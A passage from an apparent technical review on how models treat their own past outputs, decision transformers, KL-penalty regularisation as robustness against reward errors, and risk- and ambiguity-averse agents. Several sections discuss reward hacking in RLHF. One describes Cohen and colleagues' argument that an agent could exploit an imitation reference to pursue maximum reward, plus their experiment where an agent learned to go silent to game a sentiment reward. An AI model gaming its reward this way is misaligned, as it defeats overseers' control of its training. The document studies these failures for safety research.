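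OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, also kept their earlier answers more often when they could see them. This is harder to call a mistake in o1-preview, because if its earlier reasoning is no longer in the conversation, its earlier answer preserves some of what that reasoning produced.

Reasoning models do better in another test. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running total over many turns and planted errors in their earlier answers. The more errors the history contained, the more new ones the models made, even models with over 200 billion parameters. A model that correctly added to a wrong total got full marks, so the new errors were not just the planted ones carried forward. It is as if the models had inferred from the text that its writer makes mistakes, and continued accordingly.

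Qwen3 models in thinking mode, which were trained with reinforcement learning, did not show the effect even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the training may have directed the models towards success rather than likely text, or that the models may work out each turn from scratch. The models' reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers, and deleting the history also helped models without a thinking mode. Both findings favour the second explanation but do not exclude the first.

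Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, blames the training data instead. Tsui put the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. Fourteen models without reasoning training often corrected the error in the user's message but not in their own reply, with an average shortfall of 64.5 per cent. These models evidently distinguish their own words from the user's, but are less critical of their own. Ordinary training examples contain almost no self-corrections, and training one model on 5,306 examples that do contain them cut the shortfall by 76 per cent. Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut it by 89.3 per cent without any training. Reasoning models had little or no shortfall.

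This explanation is compatible with confounding. In a text without self-corrections, what the writer has already said is a good guide to what comes next. Examples of writers who change their minds weaken that link. Tsui's result also shows that reinforcement learning is not strictly necessary, although the examples came from reasoning models. However, the headline figure applies to planted errors. When Tsui showed models errors they had really made, but presented them as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent.

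Reasoning does not fully remove the problem, because a model can also take its own reasoning as evidence. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), researchers interrupted a model's reasoning about a move on a grid and inserted a sentence claiming that, on a second look, its second-choice move was correct, although the model had not taken a second look. Even when the model had given its first choice a probability of at least 95 per cent, it switched in 62.5 per cent of cases.

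### Asking for a high return

Decision transformers are sequence models that learn from recordings labelled with their total reward, called the return. To use one, you enter a high return and let the model predict the actions that go with it. Ortega and colleagues object that choosing the return is itself an action, so conditioning on the chosen return gives the model false evidence about θ.

Suppose half of all tasks are easy and half are hard, and the model's input doesn't show which it has. Option A returns 10 on an easy task and 0 on a hard one, while option B always returns 6. Experts who know the task choose A when it is easy and B when it is hard. A model asked for a return of 10 infers that the task is easy and chooses A, which returns 5 on average, less than the 6 it would get from B.

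Lucky outcomes cause a similar failure without any hidden knowledge. Suppose a bet pays 10 one time in ten and otherwise nothing, while a safe option pays 2. Everyone who earned 10 took the bet, so a model asked for 10 will take it too and earn 1 on average. Telling the model everything the recorded players knew would solve the problem with the easy and hard tasks, but not this one, because the players did not know how the bet would turn out either.

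Douglas and colleagues found another failure, which they call *predictor-policy incoherence*, in which the model mispredicts its own future behaviour rather than the world. In their example, a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, a heart in the first round wins half the time whatever follows, and everything else loses. Among players who choose at random, a first diamond leads to a win only a quarter of the time, because most of them choose a heart later. A model that learned from these players and is asked for a win therefore starts with a diamond only 1/3 of the time. Yet if it did start with a diamond, it would then play two more and win.

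Repeatedly retraining the model on its own winning games raises the share of first diamonds from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, and eventually towards 1. Douglas and colleagues prove that this process leads to an optimal policy in any finite game where the model sees the full state and initially gives every action some chance.

They also tried it on noughts and crosses, using a decision transformer trained on all 255,168 possible games. When the model moved first against a random opponent and was asked to win, it scored 0.71, with a draw counted as half a win. One round of retraining raised the score to 0.82, and a second raised it to 0.83. Their measure of incoherence fell from 4.48 to 4.05, then rose to 4.63. This does not contradict the theory, which guarantees a decline only in the limit, but it is unclear whether the better play came from reduced incoherence.

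## Policies that hedge against wrong rewards and missing knowledge

An agent with sound beliefs about the world can still do badly if its reward is wrong. Designers often guard against this by subtracting a penalty, called a *policy regulariser*, from the reward when the agent's policy π differs from a reference policy π₀, such as one that picks every action equally often. Brekelmans and colleagues prove that an agent trained with this penalty behaves as if it were playing against an imagined opponent who alters its rewards within fixed limits.

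### The penalty as an opponent

For a single decision with rewards $r(a)$, the agent maximises

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,r(a) - \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}$$

The second sum is the KL divergence of the policy from the reference, and a small β makes the penalty strong. The opponent may subtract an amount $\Delta r(a)$ from the reward of each action, or add to it by making $\Delta r(a)$ negative, as long as

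$$\sum_a \pi_0(a)\, e^{\beta \Delta r(a)} \le 1$$

Leaving every reward alone gives exactly 1, so the opponent can only lower one reward by raising another. For any change that respects this limit,

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\Big[\beta\Delta r(a) - \log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}\Big] \le \log\sum_a \pi_0(a)\,e^{\beta\Delta r(a)} \le 0$$

The first step holds because the average of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the average. The opponent can therefore cost the agent at most the KL divergence divided by β, which is exactly the penalty. The change that costs this much is

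$$\Delta r(a)=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}$$

The worst permitted change in rewards lowers the reward of actions the agent takes more often than the reference policy does, and raises the reward of the others. Subtracting the penalty therefore amounts to assuming this change.

The rewards the opponent can produce make up the *robust set*. For every reward function $r'$ in it, the agent has a guarantee:

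$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,r'(a) \;\ge\; \sum_a \pi(a)\,r(a) - \frac{1}{\beta}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

Ortega and Daniel Lee described this game for single decisions in 2014. Brekelmans and colleagues extend it to sequences of decisions and to a wider family of penalties, the α-divergences, which include the KL divergence.

### Two actions worth 1.1 and 0.8

The best policy under the KL penalty gives each action a probability proportional to $\pi_0(a)\,e^{\beta r(a)}$. Take two actions with rewards of 1.1 and 0.8, and a reference that picks each half the time:

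| β | Policy | Worst change to the rewards | Rewards after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.574, 0.426 | −0.139, +0.161 | 0.961, 0.961 |
| 10 | 0.953, 0.047 | −0.064, +0.236 | 1.036, 1.036 |

After the worst change, both actions are worth the same, so the agent gains nothing by changing its mix. This property, called *indifference*, is familiar from equilibria in game theory. A policy that isn't optimal lacks it, so it is a useful check on whether training has succeeded.

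Indifference only has to hold for actions the agent uses. For example, with the α-divergence at α = 2 and β = 10, the best policy always picks the first action, and the worst change to the rewards leaves that action worth 1.05 and the second worth 0.95.

Brekelmans and colleagues also trained an agent in a grid world where a pill gives a reward of +5 and stepping in water gives −1. In the square to the left of the pill, the opponent lowers the reward for moving right and raises the reward for moving up or down towards the water. The agent can withstand large changes like these under a strong penalty, but under a weak one it barely deviates from a fixed route and has little protection. The team confirmed that the policies were optimal by checking for indifference in every square.

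Their analysis corrects an earlier description of the robust set by Benjamin Eysenbach and Sergey Levine (2021), who studied an entropy bonus. This bonus rewards the agent for acting randomly and leads to the same policy as a KL penalty with a uniform reference. Eysenbach and Levine's limit on the opponent, $\sum_a e^{\beta\Delta r(a)} \le 1$, leaves out π₀. With two actions and unchanged rewards, the sum is 2, so the set excludes the original rewards. Eysenbach and Levine also concluded that more regularisation could make a policy less robust.

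Both oddities arise because the entropy bonus exceeds the negative KL penalty by a constant, $\frac{1}{\beta}\log n$, where $n$ is the number of actions. In the example at β = 1, this constant adds 0.693 to the guaranteed value, raising it to 1.654. No policy can achieve that value when the better action has a reward of 1.1, so the original rewards fall outside the set. Without the constant, they are inside it, and a stronger penalty gives a larger set.

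### What the guarantee leaves out

A stronger penalty protects against more changes but lowers the guaranteed value. In the example, that value falls from 1.036 at β = 10 to 0.961 at β = 1, where the penalty is stronger.

The set also excludes the ordinary mistake of overrating a single action. Suppose the first action is really worth 0.5, while the second is worth 0.8, as the designer believed. The opponent could not have made this change, because no other reward rises to balance it. At β = 1 the agent earns 0.628 on average, which is far below 0.961 but still more than the 0.5 it would earn without the penalty. No reward function in the set lowers the reference policy's average reward, so the guarantee relies on the designer not having overrated that policy.

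This restriction matters less for actions that the reference rarely takes. If the reference takes an action once in 1,000 times and β is 1, the opponent can lower that action's reward by 3 while raising each of the others by only about 0.02. The hedge is therefore most useful against overrated actions that the reference rarely takes.

That suits language models, at least in principle. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a *reward model* fitted to people's ratings provides the scores. The language model may learn to exploit the reward model's errors, which is known as *reward hacking*. According to *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), reward hacking gets worse as the language model drifts away from the reward model's training data, and a KL penalty for diverging from the original model discourages this drift.

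But the penalty takes no account of how reliable a score is. If the reference is equally likely to produce two outputs, the reward alone decides between them, as *GARDO* (2025) shows for diffusion models, which are widely used to generate images. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, therefore separate staying near a reference from hedging against doubtful rewards. They give each answer a probability distribution over rewards, for example from several reward models, and let an opponent shift that distribution at a cost τ. The answer then counts as worth

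$$-\tau\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\tau}\big]$$

For a normal distribution, this equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2τ. If two answers both have a mean reward of 1 but have standard deviations of 0.2 and 1, they are worth 0.98 and 0.5 at τ = 1. A KL penalty alone would not distinguish between them if the reference policy gave them the same probability.

The KL penalty can also be interpreted without an opponent. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the reference model as a prior belief and updates it on the assumption that the output is good. When the rewards are known, both interpretations lead to the same policy, so the mathematics gives no reason to prefer one. But Hahami and colleagues show that when the rewards are uncertain, the Bayesian interpretation adds the variance term instead of subtracting it, which would make the two answers worth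 1.02 and 1.5. Adding the term favors answers with more uncertain rewards, which is a problem for anyone worried about reward hacking.

Other methods may work better than a KL penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proposes steering training towards regions where the reward model stays accurate, and reports that this outperforms the penalty across a range of language-model experiments.

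### A reference that only imitates

The argument so far takes the reference as given. For a language model, the reference is usually a base model that has learned to predict human text, but the designer's trust is in the humans. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, argue that keeping an agent close to the base model does not keep it close to the humans that model imitates.

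Part of the problem is that KL divergence depends on direction. Training ensures that the base model gives a fair probability to whatever humans do, but not that it rules out what they never do. If humans never take some action and the base model gives it a tiny probability, an agent that copies the base model exactly has zero divergence from the base model but infinite divergence from the humans.

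Cohen and colleagues then show how a capable agent could exploit this. They consider an ideal Bayesian imitator that weighs every computable hypothesis about the humans and favours those with short programs. Each hypothesis has a variant in which the humans behave identically until some event that has never happened before, then pursue maximum reward. If the event and the reward are simple to describe, the variant's program is only slightly longer, so the imitator must give it non-negligible weight. Past data can't count against the variant relative to the original hypothesis, because both have made the same predictions so far. The agent can wait for such an event, incur a small one-off penalty for switching to the variant, and then collect nearly the maximum reward. More training data helps only by reducing the number of simple events that have never happened, and the proof shows that this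 happens extraordinarily slowly.

Cohen and colleagues' experiment tests a milder version on Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight language model. An agent plays a teacher in a conversation and receives a reward for positive sentiment in the student's replies. They gave the agent a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation (a nat is the unit of KL divergence when it is calculated with natural logarithms). With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then gave empty replies, which count as neutral and earn 0.5 out of 1. The agent used most of its budget to start the silence, because the base model assigns high probability to further silence once a conversation has gone quiet.

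With 10 nats the agent managed this only some of the time. Still, a budget of 10 nats lets an agent always do something that the base model does in about one conversation in 22,000, and the researchers doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who keeps ignoring a student like this. GPT-3.5-turbo preferred the base model's conversations to the 10-nat agent's in 84.7 per cent of comparisons, and to the 20-nat agent's in 88.7 per cent. The silences were no rarer in longer conversations with the same budget. The researchers conclude that developers should watch the total divergence rather than the divergence per token.

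The experiment supports the claim that an agent can push an imitator into simple, unhuman behaviour while incurring little penalty. It does not test the claim about unprecedented events, and the theorem concerns an uncomputable imitator. These results do not contradict Brekelmans and colleagues, whose guarantee holds for any reference the designer picks. But they mean that a bad action may be less unusual under the reference than the designer thinks, and so carry a smaller penalty.

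Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic imitator. It considers several plausible hypotheses about the humans and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If the true hypothesis is among them, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the humans' own probability of taking it, so a KL penalty for deviating from the imitator is at least as strict as one for deviating from the humans. When the hypotheses assign different probabilities, the lowest ones add up to less than 1, and the agent asks for help with the remaining probability. They could not test this imitator because there is no practical way to build it yet.

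### Risk and ambiguity

One of the agents that Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022) set out to train in *Beyond Bayes-optimality* is also meant to assume the worst among several hypotheses instead of averaging over them. Kunesch is one of three lead authors who contributed equally. The paper relies on a distinction from economics between *risk*, where the probabilities are known, as in roulette, and *ambiguity*, where they are not.

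Suppose you can choose between two boxes of ten marbles. Every marble in the left box is worth 0. In one version of the game, the right box has five green marbles worth +1 each and five red ones worth −1 each. In another, it has ten blue marbles, and you don't know what they are worth.

| Agent | Green and red marbles | Blue marbles |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal, expecting −1, 0 or +1 equally | indifferent | indifferent |
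| Risk-averse, with the same expectation | left box | left box |
| Ambiguity-averse but neutral about risk | indifferent | left box |

A *Bayes-optimal* agent looks only at the expected payoff, which is zero everywhere. A *risk-sensitive* agent also cares about the spread. If it values a box at the mean minus the variance, the green and red marbles are worth −1 to it. An *ambiguity-averse* agent keeps a set Δ of prior beliefs and values each action $a$ by the least favourable one:

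$$Q(a) = \min_{p \in \Delta} \sum_\theta p(\theta)\, \mathbb{E}[r \mid \theta, a]$$

Grau-Moya and colleagues argue, following the economist Daniel Ellsberg, that a pessimistic prior about unknown marbles does not explain the third agent's behavior. Someone who avoids a box with an unknown mix of red and green marbles because they expect mostly red should prefer the box if the two colors' payoffs are swapped. People tend to avoid it both times, which a set of priors can explain but no single prior can.

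Economists disagree about whether this is rational. Some see ambiguity aversion as a failure to form a proper belief, while others reply that it isn't sensible to act confidently on a made-up one. The disagreement matters less as evidence comes in, because each marble drawn brings the priors closer together. Eventually the worst prior is hardly different from the rest, and only risk remains.

### Training agents to be cautious or bold

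Meta-learning normally produces the first kind of agent. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) found in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* that agents trained this way on prediction and slot-machine tasks behave like Bayes-optimal agents and perform similar computations. To get the other two kinds, Grau-Moya and colleagues change the experience the agent learns from.

For risk, they make the agent's luck depend on its own valuations. If $T(o \mid a)$ is the normal probability of outcome $o$ and $V(o)$ is the agent's estimate of its value, the training environment instead uses

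$$\rho(o \mid a) \propto T(o \mid a)\,e^{\kappa V(o)}$$

When κ is negative, bad outcomes occur more often than their true probabilities. At κ = −1, a fair bet on +1 or −1 comes out as −1 about 88 per cent of the time, so the agent learns to value it at −0.76. For small κ, the learned value is roughly the mean plus κ times the variance. The exponential tilting is the same as in the opponent's attack on uncertain rewards, but here the agent experiences the bad outcomes in training. The group's *Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) had already dealt with risk in settings where the agent knows neither the dynamics nor the reward function.

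In the experiments, agents chose between a box of white marbles worth nothing and a box with some mix of white, green and red. The team tested five agents at each setting on all 66 possible mixes, with 100 orderings of the marbles, for a total of 33,000 decisions per setting. At κ = −1 the agents mostly took the safe box, and they took the risky one more often as κ rose. At κ = 0 they were nearly neutral. When the agents had to discover the contents over 20 draws, those with κ at or below zero always tried the safe box first. This is a good first move because all the marbles in that box are the same, so one draw reveals what they are worth.

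Responding to ambiguity requires a way to notice that something is new. The team trained 20 agents separately on white, green and red marbles. These agents value familiar colours similarly but tend to disagree about a colour they have never seen. A further agent, the top-level policy, receives only the average and spread of their valuations. It also trains with blue marbles, which are new to the other 20, and so learns whether disagreement tends to come with good or bad outcomes.

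The test used yellow marbles, which none of the agents had seen. The 20 agents disagreed more when there were more yellow marbles. The top-level policy avoided the box with yellow marbles if blue marbles had given it a reward of -1 in training, and sought that box out if they had given it a reward of 1 or 2.

A similar result held in a grid world with 20 marbles, across 200 random layouts of 80 steps each. Agents that had received a reward of +1 for blue marbles picked up more of the unfamiliar grey marbles than agents that had received −1. The second, more cautious group also collected slightly fewer of the good green marbles, because they had more marbles to avoid. Here the top-level policy received all the individual valuations as input, and it responded to unusual averages as well as to disagreement.

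The method trains a general response to novelty, which the designer sets by choosing the reward for the blue marbles. An agent that has only encountered harmless unfamiliar things will approach dangerous ones. The tests also replace one new colour with another, which is about the easiest form of novelty to recognise.

### Doubt in language models' rewards

Some recent methods against reward hacking use a closely related idea. In *best-of-N* sampling, a language model writes several answers and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proposes lowering the scores of uncertain answers, whereas earlier work kept the choice close to what the language model would normally write. Hahami and colleagues combine the scores of several reward models using a formula with a parameter τ. A very large τ gives the average score, which a Bayes-optimal agent would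 use, while a very small τ gives the lowest score, which is the ambiguity-averse rule applied to reward models. In between, the formula treats disagreement among the reward models much as a risk-averse agent treats a spread of payoffs, so the difference between risk and ambiguity becomes one of degree.

These methods set in advance how to respond to uncertainty, whereas the top-level policy of Grau-Moya and colleagues learns how to respond. Fixed pessimism seems better against reward hacking, because searching for high scores tends to find answers that the reward model has overrated. Both approaches depend on the models disagreeing when they are wrong. As Hahami and colleagues note, reward models can share the same failures, and then even the lowest score may be too high.
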